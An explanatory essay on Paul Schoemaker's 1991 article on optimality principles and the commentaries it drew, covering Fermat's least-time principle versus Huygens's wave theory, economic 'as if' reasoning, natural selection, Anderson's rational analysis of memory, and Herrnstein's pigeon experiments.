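# Paul Schoemaker's "The quest for optimality" (1991) and the debate over whether nature optimizes

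## What Schoemaker asked and argued

An optimality principle is a statement that a system maximizes or minimizes some quantity, given constraints. Physicists, chemists, biologists and economists all rely on such principles: light takes the quickest route between two points, a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, natural selection favours the organisms that leave the most offspring, and a consumer buys what she likes best among the things she can afford. Banga and Sager (2024), in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, trace this kind of reasoning to the legend of Queen Dido, who had to enclose as much land as she could with a strip of bull's hide, and to the Roman scholar Varro, who thought that bees build hexagonal cells because that shape stores honey with the least wax.

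In every case, the mathematics consists of a set $Y$ of possible outcomes, a function $\phi$ that gives each outcome a number, and a claim that the actual outcome is the one with the smallest number. (Maximizing is the same with the sign of $\phi$ reversed.) The cases differ in how easy it is to see why the claim should hold. A consumer has aims and can compare ways of reaching them. Scientists describe light, proteins and genes in the same terms, often with much better results, even though these have no aims.

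In *The quest for optimality*, Paul Schoemaker (1991) asked whether the optimizing belongs to nature or to the scientist who describes it. He was then at the Center for Decision Research in the University of Chicago's business school. He had a first degree in physics and a doctorate in decision sciences, and had already written a survey of expected utility theory (1982) and a chapter on optimality principles in science (1984). Two researchers at the same centre, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), had asked in a section heading of their review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, whether optimal decisions are reasonable. So he came from a group that compared real decisions with optimal ones, at a university whose economists were the best-known advocates of explaining behaviour by maximization.

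The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (BBS), which publishes target articles on significant and controversial subjects, each with commentaries from other researchers and the author's response. The journal's note on this format accompanies *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018), a later target article on a related theme. Schoemaker's article took up about ten pages, and the next twenty-two contained 27 commentaries by 31 authors, from psychology, biology, philosophy, mathematics and economics. BBS also prints later exchanges. In 2003 the linguist Hans-Martin Gaertner reopened the argument about physics in *Huygens' Principle*, and Schoemaker replied.

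### Explaining by ends and explaining by causes

A teleological explanation explains a process by the goal it serves, while a causal explanation explains an outcome by the earlier events and mechanisms that produce it. For example, "She went to the kitchen to get a glass of water" is a teleological explanation, and a description of how thirst, nerves and muscles led her there is a causal one.

Explanations by purpose and by cause are compatible when applied to people, because a wish for water can be one of the causes of a walk. They are harder to reconcile in physics. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. One can say that the marble ends up where its potential energy is lowest, which describes the end state but not the path. Or one can say that gravity pulls the marble down the slope, friction gradually stops it, and no force is left to move it at the bottom. Both explanations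 give the same resting place for a smooth bowl. If the bowl has a dent halfway up and the marble sticks there, the causal explanation already covers the case, but the energy explanation must be amended to specify which nearby positions the marble could reach.

Schoemaker's main physical example was Fermat's principle of least time, from optics, in which he found both teleological and causal considerations. He argued that both rest on "poorly understood psychological primitives". If that is right, the feeling that a causal account explains something while a teleological one only redescribes it comes partly from how human minds work, and can't by itself settle which kind of account is better.

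Many philosophers and scientists have been less even-handed. *A Sharper Image* (2020) notes that Hermann von Helmholtz described least action, the general principle behind much of mechanics, as a leitmotif of the whole of physics, but that distrust of teleological principles has persisted. It also draws on Gerd Sommerhoff, who tried to make teleology respectable by treating it as an objective property of a system, which an observer can establish from the system's behaviour over time without assuming conscious purpose. On this view, "light takes the quickest route" can be both teleological and true even though light has no conscious purpose. But because this view makes goal-directedness a pattern in behaviour, finding it does not show whether the system contains an optimizing process, meaning a mechanism that reaches its outcome by comparing or selecting among alternatives.

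### A heuristic of science

Schoemaker's subtitle, "A positive heuristic of science?", uses a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos argued that scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of claims that its members agree not to give up. When predictions fail, they adjust a belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core. The negative heuristic is the rule against aiming refutations at the core. The positive heuristic is a "partially articulated set of suggestions or hints" about what to work out next.

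Lakatos's main example is Newton, who began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law of motion ruled that model out, so he let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. Next he added more planets, then gave the bodies size, then let them spin and wobble, then let the planets pull on one another. Newton knew that the early models were false, and for most of this sequence the programme, rather than observations, determined the order of work. Lakatos also mentions the followers of Descartes, who believed that the universe is a huge clockwork and therefore looked for a mechanism of pushes behind every phenomenon.

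Optimality fits this description rather well. A scientist who adopts it looks for the quantity that a new phenomenon maximizes or minimizes and, if the fit is poor, for a constraint that the model leaves out. Schoemaker cites Lakatos's 1970 essay on research programmes in the target article, so he probably borrowed the term "heuristic" deliberately, but he does not use it in quite Lakatos's sense. Lakatos was explicit that he meant particular programmes, not science as a whole, whereas Schoemaker asked about a heuristic that optics, genetics and price theory might share although they have no hard core in common. In the 2003 exchange with Gaertner, he called the search for optimality a powerful heuristic and then noted the apparent paradox, since "heuristics are by definition not optimal". That remark makes sense only if a heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works, which is how decision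 researchers use the word.

Whether optimality is more than a heuristic was the question that Schoemaker put to his commentators. He offered them five answers:

- Optimality may be an organizing principle of nature. In that case the world really does economize on something, and physicists discovered this about light in the way they discovered its speed.
- It may be a set of relatively unconnected techniques. The calculus that works for both light and shoppers would then show no more kinship between them than the use of arithmetic for both.
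- It may be a normative principle for rational choice and social organization, a standard for how people ought to decide and how they ought to arrange their institutions. People who fall short of a standard do not refute it.
- It may be a metaphysical way of looking at the world, which scientists bring to the evidence instead of drawing it from the evidence.
- Or it may be something else still.

The metaphysical answer need not be a dismissal. McDonough's *Leibniz and the miracle creed behind modern physics* recounts how Leibniz, who believed that ours is the best of all possible worlds, concluded that a Principle of Optimality must govern it. Hardly anyone accepts his premise now, but the principle led to one of the deepest ideas in theoretical physics.

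Commentators need not give the same answer for every science, and there is a reason to expect the answers to differ. In a passage that Gaertner quotes, Schoemaker wrote that physics is the most sophisticated of the sciences that use optimality and has "the fewest a priori arguments" for it. Economists can say in advance that a buyer might maximize something because buyers want things. Optimality principles work better in physics, even though physicists have no comparable reason to expect light to optimize anything.

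### The warning from economics

Schoemaker used economics to show how the idea of optimality can mislead. He argued that optimality considerations are extremely flexible, which invites three errors: searching selectively for confirming evidence, rationalizing after the fact, and confusing prediction with explanation.

An invented case shows how they arise. Ann pays $30 for a kettle that another shop, ten minutes' walk away, sells for $22. If she cares only about kettles and money, she has made an $8 mistake. An economist who expects people to maximize will look for a missing cost. The obvious candidate is the cost of search, since Ann may not have known about the other shop, and finding out would have taken time worth more than $8 to her. Suppose it then turns out that she had seen the lower price. The economist can still say that she wanted to avoid the walk, which takes twenty minutes there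 and back, so her time must be worth at least $24 an hour to her. But the next day Ann walks the same twenty minutes to save $3 on coffee, which implies that her time is worth at most $9 an hour. The two figures contradict each other, so the economist adds a taste to the model, assuming that Ann likes the man who runs the shop where she bought the kettle, and both purchases are optimal again.

If we set $\phi(y^*) = 0$ for Ann's purchase $y^*$ and $\phi(y) = 1$ for everything else she could have done, her purchase minimizes $\phi$. The same construction works for any other action she might have taken, so the claim that she optimizes is empty until someone fixes $\phi$ and $Y$ without looking at what she did. The economist Lawrence Boland made a related argument in a 1981 paper that Schoemaker cites. He argued that nobody can refute the bare claim that every decision maker maximizes something,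 because a critic would have to show that someone maximizes nothing at all. Boland concluded that criticizing the hypothesis is futile, though one could just as well conclude that the bare hypothesis is not worth much.

Ann's case shows all three errors. The economist looked for a reason that would make the purchase sensible and stopped on finding one, without checking whether Ann had misread a price tag. He added her fondness for the shopkeeper to the model after the purchase, because it fitted. He may also confuse prediction with explanation. Suppose the revised model correctly predicts that Ann will buy her next toaster at the same shop. The economist may feel that the model has now explained her behavior, but she could also have gone back out of habit, or because she knew of no other shop that sells toasters. The correct prediction doesn't show which explanation is right.

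*The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) describes the same pattern in research on unselfish behaviour. Its author, who had agreed to mentor a young academic at another university, imagines an interviewer asking whether the motive was future favours, the CV or reputation among colleagues. The author says no to each. Agreeing was partly in character, and the request had come at a time that was not too busy. The author thinks this could be a complete explanation, but expects that a mainstream theorist would insist on looking further.

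Adding a cost to a model is sometimes legitimate, though. Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from its predicted orbit. The Newtonian blames an unseen smaller planet. When telescopes do not find it, he blames a cloud of cosmic dust for hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. This looks like the case of the economist and Ann, but Lakatos regards it as good science because every repair adds a new claim that can be checked, and some of these claims turn out to be true. A programme whose repairs lack this property is degenerating.

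Search costs can pass the same test. If they account for Ann's $8, the price gap between shops should narrow once prices are online, and people should search harder before buying a car than before buying a kettle. Even if the explanation is Ann's fondness for the shopkeeper, she should start walking when he retires. Such explanations become a problem when nobody works out what they predict. For optimality models in biology, Banga and Sager recommend a safeguard from data science, which would also work for explanations of shopping. They advise keeping the data that suggest a model separate from the data used to test it.

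### Friedman's defence

The third error Schoemaker identifies is an error only if explanation requires more than prediction. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), the Chicago economist Milton Friedman had argued that economists should not worry about the difference between the two. Schoemaker cites the essay, which remains the standard defence of maximization as an "as if" assumption.

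Friedman argues that every useful theory leaves things out, since a theory with perfectly realistic assumptions would have to include even the colour of the trader's eyes. He therefore judges a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, not by how realistic its assumptions are. A model that assumes an expert billiard player knows the equations of motion and can solve them at a glance will predict his shots very well, even though nobody believes the assumption. It works because he would not be an expert if he usually missed. Similarly, treating the leaves on a tree as if each had sought out the most sunlight it could get correctly implies that leaves will be denser on the sunny side.

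The strongest part of the argument concerns firms. Managers may set prices by habit or guesswork, but firms whose habits happen to come close to maximizing profit will grow, while the others will tend to lose money and close. Competition then makes "firms maximize profit" roughly true of the firms that survive, whether or not their managers are trying to maximize it. This gives economists a reason to expect the assumption to keep working in cases not yet observed, which a good record alone would not provide.

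Put this way, the defence does not justify tastes assumed after the fact, because a taste that predicts nothing fails Friedman's test as well as Lakatos's. The defence also has the advantage of economy. Schoemaker granted in his 2003 reply to Gaertner that deriving the same conclusions from a realistic model of how people decide would take "much heavier machinery".

The defence is weaker for Ann than for the firm, however. Competition may push firms towards the maximum, but no similar selection acts on shoppers, since nobody goes bankrupt by overpaying for a kettle. The "as if" model can also fail when conditions change. If the billiard table is tilted slightly, the equations still give the right shot, but the expert will miss for a while because he was never using them. Someone who knew how he actually aims could have predicted the misses, but they can't be predicted from the "as if" model.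 Economists often want predictions for changed conditions, such as a new tax or a new kind of market.

Other economists and decision theorists have asked for more than Friedman did. In his Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon (1978) praised the descriptive theory of economics for rivaling the finest theories of physics in mathematical beauty, then immediately turned to its relevance to the real world. *How not to do decision theory* (2010) gives economic theory two goals, prediction and understanding, and argues that a model's interpretation affects whether and how economists should use it.

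*Optimality Explanations* defends biologists' optimality models by arguing that they can provide understanding on their own. Such a model sets out the constraints and trade-offs that a system faces, idealizes a good deal, and so gives an equilibrium explanation, which shows why the system would end up at a certain point without tracing the path it took to get there. This may be all someone needs to understand why animals choose the richer of two foods that are equally easy to find and process.

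Schoemaker also wrote in the target article that each optimality principle "begs for" a "process explanation", a phrase that Gaertner later used against him. For a firm, the process might be competition, and for an animal, natural selection. For Ann, it would be whatever goes on in her head between seeing the kettle and paying for it. The process for a ray of light is much harder to identify.

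## Light and least time: a fact about nature or a way of describing it?

A straight stick standing half in water looks bent because light changes direction where it leaves the water. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat explained this change of direction with what is now called Fermat's principle, that light going from one point to another takes the path that needs the least time. Light is slower in water than in air, so the quickest path between a point in one and a point in the other usually bends at the surface.

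In *Fermat's Principle of Least Time*, the physicist Michael Fowler borrows an illustration from Richard Feynman. A lifeguard who runs three times as fast as he swims sees a swimmer in trouble some way along the shore. He will spend too long in the water if he heads straight for her, and he will run too far if he waits to enter the water until he is directly opposite her. The quickest route enters the water between these two entry points.

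### Snell's law from least time

Suppose light starts at a point A, at height $a$ above the water, and ends at a point B, at depth $b$ below it and a horizontal distance $L$ away. Within the air and within the water the quickest path is straight, so the only open question is where the light crosses the surface. If it crosses at a horizontal distance $x$ from A, and its speed is $v_1$ in air and $v_2$ in water, the journey takes

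$$T(x) = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 + x^2}}{v_1} + \frac{\sqrt{b^2 + (L-x)^2}}{v_2}.$$

At the minimum the derivative of $T$ is zero:

$$\frac{dT}{dx} = \frac{x}{v_1\sqrt{a^2+x^2}} - \frac{L-x}{v_2\sqrt{b^2+(L-x)^2}} = \frac{\sin\theta_1}{v_1} - \frac{\sin\theta_2}{v_2} = 0.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles that the ray makes with the perpendicular to the surface, in air and in water. Rearranging gives Snell's law of refraction:

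$$\frac{\sin\theta_1}{\sin\theta_2} = \frac{v_1}{v_2}.$$

Water has a refractive index of 1.333, so light travels about 1.333 times slower in it than in air. If light arrives at 45°, $\sin\theta_2 = 0.7071/1.333 = 0.5305$, and the ray continues at about 32°. If both end points are 1 m from the surface, they are 1.626 m apart horizontally. The table gives the travel time for several crossing points, in units of the time light takes to travel 1 m in air.

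| Crossing point (metres along the surface from A) | Travel time |
|---|---|
| 0.81 (straight line from A to B) | 3.007 |
| 0.90 | 2.992 |
| 1.00 (Snell's law) | 2.987 |
| 1.10 | 2.993 |
| 1.20 | 3.011 |

The bent path is about 1.6 cm longer than the straight line, but it is quicker because less of it lies in the water. The travel time changes very little near the best crossing point. Moving the crossing by 10 cm adds about 0.2% to the travel time, and moving it by 1 cm adds about 0.002%.

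Fermat could have tried minimizing distance instead of time. Least distance gives the right answer for light in open air and for a flat mirror, but MathPages points out in *Stationary Paths* that it would rule out refraction, since the shortest path into water is a straight line. Least time covers all three cases. Fermat's choice also committed him to a claim that people could check, even if changing the minimized quantity until it fits may look like what the economist did for Ann and her kettle. If light takes the path of least time, Snell's law requires it to be slower in water than in air. Newton thought that light was a stream of particles, which, as Fowler explains, would bend the right way only if they sped up on entering the water. Nobody could measure the speed of light in water until the nineteenth century, when it turned out to be slower, so Fermat's choice passes the test that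 Lakatos set for repairs to a theory.

Some light takes a path of greatest time rather than least time. The derivative of the travel time is zero in both cases, so physicists require only that the time be stationary, meaning that a small change in the path leaves the time unchanged to first order.

Light reflected from a curved mirror does not always take the quickest path. If a lamp is at one focus of an elliptical mirror and an eye is at the other, every path from the lamp to the mirror to the eye has the same length, and light reaches the eye by all of them. If a flat mirror that touches the ellipse at one point replaces the elliptical one, the rest of the flat mirror lies outside the ellipse. A bounce anywhere else would make the path longer, so the actual reflection takes the least time. If the new mirror instead curves more sharply than the ellipse, the points near the contact point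 lie inside the ellipse. A bounce at any of them would make the path shorter, yet the light that reaches the eye from that part of the mirror bounces at the contact point, where the path is longest. SEG Wiki's *Fermat’s principle* illustrates both the maximum and the minimum, and vCalc's *The principle of least time* concludes that the principle is really one of "least or greatest time". The maximum is hard to reconcile with the idea that nature economizes on time.

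### What happens on the other paths

Claude Clerselier, a leading authority on light in Fermat's day, denied that the principle of least time could be the cause of light's path. In a passage quoted in the magazine Nautilus, he objected that such a cause would attribute knowledge to nature, which acts "without foreknowledge, without choice". To take the quickest route from point A to point B, light would need to know at the start where B was and how long the other routes would take.

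Schoemaker answered this old worry with a passage from Feynman's lectures. Feynman asks whether light smells the nearby paths and checks them against each other, and replies, "yes, it does, in a way". Citing the quantum theory behind this remark, Schoemaker wrote that Fermat's principle has "considerable justification" and fits a deeper reality that nobody recognized in Fermat's time.

In the quantum account, every path from A to B contributes an arrow. The arrow's direction depends on the travel time, as the direction of a clock's hand depends on the hour. To find how likely the light is to arrive at B, a physicist lays all the arrows end to end, draws an arrow from the start of the first to the tip of the last, and squares its length. *(Photons / All possible paths / Accumulated probability)* (2020), a commentary on the lectures, uses a thought experiment to explain why all paths count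 even in empty space. Each hole drilled in a plate between the source and the screen adds a route. Adding more plates and drilling until nothing is left of any of them leaves empty space, and the sum then includes every possible path.

Fowler works out the sum for light entering a denser medium, assuming that every path consists of two straight pieces and contributes equally. If a path crosses the surface at a distance $x$ from the stationary path, its arrow is rotated from the stationary path's arrow by an angle $\phi = ax^2$, where $a$ depends on the wavelength and the geometry. Near $x = 0$ the angle hardly changes, so the arrows line up and add. Further out it changes increasingly fast, so the arrows cancel. Nearly all of the total comes from a strip about $1/\sqrt{a}$ wide.

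For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and the distances in the example above, $1/\sqrt{a}$ is about 0.4 mm. One centimetre from the stationary crossing point, two paths only 0.02 mm apart are half a wavelength out of step and cancel each other. The wavelength is so short compared with everyday distances that the light seems to follow a single line.

The other paths have observable effects. If a screen covers the water except for a slit 0.1 mm wide where the least-time path crosses the surface, it blocks only the neighbouring paths. But the light no longer continues as a narrow ray, and a metre further on it has spread over several millimetres. So Fermat's principle is more than a convenient summary of where rays go, because the alternatives it compares with the actual path affect what the light does.

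Even so, I would not call this an optimizing process. As the curved mirrors show, the arrows reinforce one another wherever the travel time is stationary, whether it is the shortest, the longest or the same for every path. The process does not rank the paths by speed or give quicker ones more weight. The travel time is a minimum in the water example because the surface is flat.

### Minimality without optimality

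In his 1991 commentary on Schoemaker's paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober found its examples too varied to discuss under one name. He first separated claims of minimality, which put options in order, from claims of optimality, which add a value judgment. It is a fact that a travel time of 2.987 is shorter than one of 3.007, but calling the shorter time better is a further claim.

Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, applies the distinction to light. He calls a physicist's reasoning that light minimizes its travel time "extremal thinking" and denies that it is optimization. The physicist does not claim that one path is better than another. Light bends at the surface, but not because bending benefits the light, the air or the water.

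His 1991 commentary also divided claims about minimality by their function. Some are extremum descriptions, which state only that a quantity is at a minimum or maximum, not how it got there. Others hypothesize an optimizing process. Still others are methodological recommendations about what scientists should look for or which hypothesis they should prefer.

A process can select among alternatives whether or not the one it selects is better, as when a machine weighs apples and keeps only the heaviest. With light, no path is better for anything, and no mechanism picks out the quickest. Fermat's principle therefore only describes an extremum or, strictly, a stationary value. It has also been a good guide for research, because physicists who looked for similar principles elsewhere found them.

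Snell's law follows from $dT/dx = 0$, an equation that would be the same if the time were at a maximum. At a flat surface the time is in fact a minimum, but the law does not depend on this. The title of another 1991 commentary, F. L. Bookstein's "Optimality as a mathematical rhetoric for zeroes", fits this feature of the derivation, whether or not Bookstein had it in mind.

### Huygens against Fermat

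Gaertner argued in 2003 that physicists can do without the minimum. In 1678 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens derived Snell's law from the idea that light is a wave. Every point on a wavefront acts as the source of a small new wave, and the surface that touches all these small waves is the wavefront a moment later.

Suppose a straight wavefront reaches the water at a slant, so that one end touches the surface at a point P while the other end is still in the air. In a time $t$ the far end travels $v_1 t$ and reaches the surface at Q. Meanwhile the wavelet from P spreads a distance $v_2 t$ into the water. The old and new wavefronts form two right-angled triangles with the same longest side, PQ, which gives

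$$\sin\theta_1 = \frac{v_1 t}{PQ}, \qquad \sin\theta_2 = \frac{v_2 t}{PQ}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives Snell's law. The construction involves no destination, no rival paths and no minimum.

Gaertner added that Feynman's account supports Huygens at least as much as Fermat, because arrows that reinforce and cancel match Huygens's wavelets very well. He is right, since the sum over paths is close to Huygens's picture with the phases that Augustin Fresnel added in the nineteenth century, and the stationary path is a result of the sum.

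But Gaertner saw an objection to his own argument. If causal and teleological explanations both rest on poorly understood psychological primitives, as Schoemaker had written, then preferring Huygens might be just a psychological bias. So Gaertner looked for a defect in Fermat's principle that did not depend on such preferences, and found one in reflection. If light takes the quickest path from A to B, it goes straight there and never touches a mirror, so the principle, taken literally, implies that reflection does not exist. Feynman had avoided this by adding a rule that the light must strike the mirror on its way. Gaertner thought that such rules only hide the problem. He argued that using the principle at all means violating the requirement that physical influences pass only between neighbouring places.

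In his reply to Gaertner, Schoemaker accepted the derivation and the need for a boundary condition, but said that every theory needs boundary conditions. Once the light is required to touch the mirror, least time gives the right answer with little work. Suppose A is 1 m from a flat mirror, B is 2 m from it, and they are 3 m apart along its length. A straight line from A to B's mirror image, 2 m behind the glass, crosses the mirror 1 m along from A. The path that bounces there is 4.24 m long, compared with 4.30 m for a bounce at the halfway point. Schoemaker challenged Gaertner to find an equally simple wave explanation.

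The same drawing also shows how wavelets account for the light's path. Every point on the mirror is as far from A as it is from A's own mirror image, so the wavelets leaving the mirror are the same as those a lamp at the image would have produced. The reflected light therefore reaches B along the straight line from A's image, which crosses the mirror at the same point as before.

Each man is partly right about the boundary condition. Anyone who looks at a lamp beside a mirror sees both the lamp and its reflection, so light takes more than one route to the eye. This refutes the claim that light takes only the quickest path, but not the more careful principle that it takes paths of stationary time. That principle still needs the extra rule that the reflected path must touch the mirror, because a path that cut the corner just in front of it would be shorter. Wave theorists also need an extra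 assumption, that the surface reflects waves. But their assumption describes the mirror, while Fermat's describes the route the light must take, and only the first looks like a cause. Light would violate the requirement about neighbouring places only if its destination really helped determine its path, which is not how waves travel.

More broadly, Schoemaker argued that Gaertner had judged the two theories on a single criterion, the absence of teleology. He listed ten criteria of his own, including simplicity, new predictions, breadth of application and use by working scientists. He thought that Fermat's account was far easier to explain to high school students and that it might predict better, since it had correctly predicted how light behaves in converging lenses. He concluded that neither theory was clearly better overall.

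Neither of these advantages is as large as he suggested. He described Huygens's account as an interference pattern of waves out of phase, but that is Fresnel's later theory. Huygens's own derivation of Snell's law needs only two triangles. The wave theory also made a more striking prediction. Fowler recounts how the mathematician Siméon Poisson tried to discredit Fresnel by showing that his theory put a bright spot in the middle of a ball's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, which the principle of least time does not predict. This result answers Gaertner's worry about bias better than reflection does, because the spot appears whatever kind of explanation people prefer.

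It is also misleading to treat the two accounts as rivals, since the wave theory explains why Fermat's principle holds and where it fails. A lens designer can use least time because it is convenient, as Schoemaker recommended, and still agree with Gaertner that nature does not optimize. Schoemaker came close to this position when he warned against taking the optimality "too literally, as though it were a deep scientific truth".

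Schoemaker ended by noting that optimality arguments seem "so deeply flawed in their explicit assumption that nature optimizes", yet they explain known phenomena and even predict new ones. He was not sure that anyone had a really good account of why. There is one for light, which he had used in 1991. Contributions from different paths add up only where the travel time is stationary. Mechanics has a similar explanation, with a quantity called action in place of time. But this reasoning depends on phases that reinforce and cancel, which doesn't happen when a shopper chooses a kettle or zebras evolve to run faster. If optimality arguments work there too, they must work for other reasons. For the zebras, Sober's explanation is that natural selection spreads traits because they are good for the animals that have them.

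## Organisms, minds and markets: hypothesis, standard or loose label?

The biologists, psychologists and decision researchers who commented on Schoemaker's article could not appeal to the physics of waves, so they needed other reasons to expect or doubt optimality. The titles of their commentaries range widely and include Martin Daly's "Natural selection doesn't have goals, but it's the reason organisms do", Geoffrey Miller's "Two dynamic criteria for validating claims of optimality", Alexander Rinnooy Kan's "Optimality as a prescriptive tool", James Mazur's "Straining the word 'optimal'" and Stephen Lea's "Why optimality is not worth arguing about".

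A biologist who calls a trait optimal is usually proposing a hypothesis that evidence could refute. A decision researcher may use the word for a standard that people ought to meet but often don't. Other researchers doubt that the word is very useful for either purpose, because it is too loose or because real behaviour often falls short of the optimum.

### What natural selection maximizes

The title of Daly's commentary distinguishes natural selection, which has no goals, from the goal-seeking animals it produces. In Sober's zebra example, speed spreads because fast zebras escape lions more often than slow ones, but that doesn't mean the zebras end up better off.

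Suppose that fast zebras kick up more dust, and that lions find herds by looking for dust and then chase the slow members. Within any herd the fast zebras do better, so speed spreads. But as the herd gets faster, lions find it more often, so every zebra's chances get worse and average fitness falls.

The opposite can happen too. Sober describes a case in which the fastest zebras carry two different versions of a gene, A and a. To put invented numbers on it, let these zebras have a fitness of 1, those with two copies of A a fitness of 0.9, and those with two copies of a a fitness of 0.8. If zebras mate at random and $p$ is the share of A among all copies of the gene, average fitness is

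$$\bar{w} = 1 - 0.1p^2 - 0.2(1-p)^2.$$

Selection moves the population to the maximum of this function, at $p = 2/3$. At that point only 44% of the zebras are fast, because two fast parents pass on matching copies to half their foals. Average fitness is as high as the rules of inheritance allow, but the fittest trait has not spread to the whole population. The plural in the title of geneticist James Crow's commentary, "Some optimality principles in evolution", matters because "selection maximizes fitness" can be true of the winning trait and false of the population, or the other way round.

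Biologists had been arguing for over a decade about how often selection produces the best available trait. Schoemaker and four of the commentaries cited Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's "The spandrels of San Marco" (1979), the best-known attack on the assumption that it usually does. As Sober points out, Gould and Lewontin agreed with their opponents that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. The open question is how powerful it is, since chance, genetics or lack of time can keep a population from reaching the optimum. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, therefore ask for tests that can tell an optimal trait from one that selection has merely influenced. A zebra that runs faster than its ancestors is evidence of selection, but to show that its speed is optimal, a biologist needs to know how much more food it would need, or how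 much more often it would break a leg, if it ran a little faster.

### A memory fitted to its surroundings

The psychologist John Anderson applied this kind of hypothesis to the mind. His commentary, "Optimality and human memory", drew on a model he had published with Robert Milson in 1989. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, sets out the method in six steps. The researcher specifies the goals of a mental system, models the environment to which it is adapted, assumes as little as possible about its computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour, compares this with experimental results, and starts again if the predictions are wrong.

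For memory, the goal is to find what is needed now without wasting effort on what isn't. A librarian deciding which books to keep near the desk has much the same problem and can go only by past borrowing. (Anderson's commentary in fact cited a study of library loans.) In a simplified version of the model, if a memory has been useful $n$ times in the past $t$ days, the best estimate of how often it will be useful per day is

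$$\frac{n + v}{t + b},$$

where $v$ and $b$ describe how useful memories are in general. Take $v = 1$ and $b = 20$, so that an average memory is useful once in 20 days. A colleague's name that came up nine times in the past 80 days gets an estimate of 10/100, or 0.1 a day. An acquaintance's name that came up once gets 0.02. If neither name comes up again, the estimate for the colleague halves after 100 more days but needs another 200 days to halve again.

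If we also assume that memories become available one at a time, the best retrieval policy is to check the most likely first and give up when $pG < C$, where $p$ is the chance that the next memory is the right one, $G$ is the value of finding it and $C$ is the cost of checking. If $G$ is 40 times $C$ and the daily estimate is used for $p$, the search should stop once $p$ falls below 0.025. The acquaintance's name is already below that threshold, and the colleague's name reaches it after 300 days of silence.

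People forget in roughly this way, losing a lot soon after learning and progressively less later, and they keep well-practised material longer. On Anderson's account, forgetting is what a good filing system would do with items it will probably not need. The full model also allows memories to lose relevance as they age, and it uses the current situation as evidence, so a question about the office makes the colleague's name easier to find.

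Critics, including Herbert Simon, objected that a theorist can invent whatever environment makes the data look optimal. Anderson concedes that most rational analyses lack hard evidence about the environments people live in, but he and Lael Schooler measured one for memory. They treated each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand on the reader to recall what it referred to, and found that the pattern of these demands resembled the one the memory model assumed. Researchers later used much larger collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments, which led them to change the model and make precise predictions for new memory experiments.

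This is a better procedure than the economist followed with Ann and her kettle, because nobody chose the headlines to fit a forgetting curve, so the headlines could have contradicted the model. The old danger returns at the sixth step, because a researcher who starts again after every failure will eventually find some goal or environment that fits. Anderson acknowledges that rational analyses mostly reconstruct known results, though in 1997 he and Schooler also predicted a new one, about how recency and context combine to help people complete words.

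Even an excellent fit would not show that the brain contains an optimizing process. Memory traces that fade with time and strengthen with use could produce much the same curve without the brain comparing any alternatives. Anderson now uses the analysis to help design such mechanisms in ACT-R, a computer model of the mind.

### A standard that people need not meet

An operations researcher can compute the cheapest delivery route without believing that drivers already take it, and the computation would be of little use if they did. Rinnooy Kan's title refers to optimality in this sense. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whose 1991 commentary was called "Optimality as an evaluative standard in the study of decision-making", takes a similar view. In a comment published in 2012, he described research on judgment and decision making as applied psychology that aims to improve decisions or keep them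 from getting worse. Researchers need criteria for that, and normative models supply them.

An example from the Harvard psychologist Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), shows optimality used as a standard. He found informally that many people would rather have $100 tomorrow than $115 a week later, which implies that they discount the future by more than 15% a week. At 15% a week, $140,000 paid a year after tomorrow is worth $97.69 tomorrow, so they should also prefer the $100 to the $140,000. Everyone he asked took the $140,000. Most of those who had chosen $100 tomorrow also preferred $115 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52, although the wait for the extra $15 was again one week.

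No constant weekly discount rate produces all these choices. Someone testing whether people maximize would count them as evidence against the hypothesis. Baron keeps the standard and treats the choices as a reason to look for ways to help people choose. Eldar Shafir's title, "Rational agents, real people and the quest for optimality", also distinguishes the standard from actual behavior, and he cited work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how the wording of a problem changes what people choose.

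Researchers who keep the standard separate from the description are no longer tempted to defend every choice as optimal by assuming a new taste or drawback. They still have to explain where the standard comes from. Baron's examples include estimates of city populations, which anyone can check against the right answer. There is no such answer for choosing a career or a kettle. *What Does It Mean To Be A Rational Decision Maker? (2015)* argues that maximizing is often the wrong goal even as a norm, because the value of an outcome depends partly on the context in which someone chooses it. Ann might reasonably prefer a life in which she doesn't compare kettle prices. A decision researcher can't fault her without first establishing what she is trying to achieve, and her behaviour alone doesn't show that.

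### Pigeons that earn less than they could

In a 1981 paper that Schoemaker cited, Mazur reported that optimization theory failed to predict how pigeons divided their responses between two options. Michael Davison, in his commentary, cited a 1990 article in which Herrnstein made a more general case against optimization theory. Herrnstein accepted rational choice theory as a guide to how people should behave but rejected it as an account of how they do. His alternative was the matching law, according to which animals divide their behaviour so that every option they use yields the same reward per unit of time or effort.

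In an experiment he ran with Gene Heyman, pigeons could switch between two sources of food with a single peck. Both supplied food at irregular intervals. The clock for the first source ran all the time, and any food that came due was held until the pigeon next visited. The clock for the second ran only while the pigeon was there. The best strategy was to spend most of the time at the second source and visit the first just often enough to collect the waiting food.

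An example with invented rates shows why matching does badly here. Suppose that 45 portions an hour become available at the first source and a pigeon collects them all however briefly it visits, while the second source yields 60 portions for every hour the pigeon spends there.

| Share of time at first source | Portions per hour spent at first source | Portions per hour spent at second source | Total per hour |
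|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 60 | 99 |
| 50% | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| 75% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A bird that goes wherever the average return is higher will spend more and more time at the first source until both sources give the same average return, as in the last row. By then it has lost 39% of its food and gets less than if it had split its time evenly.

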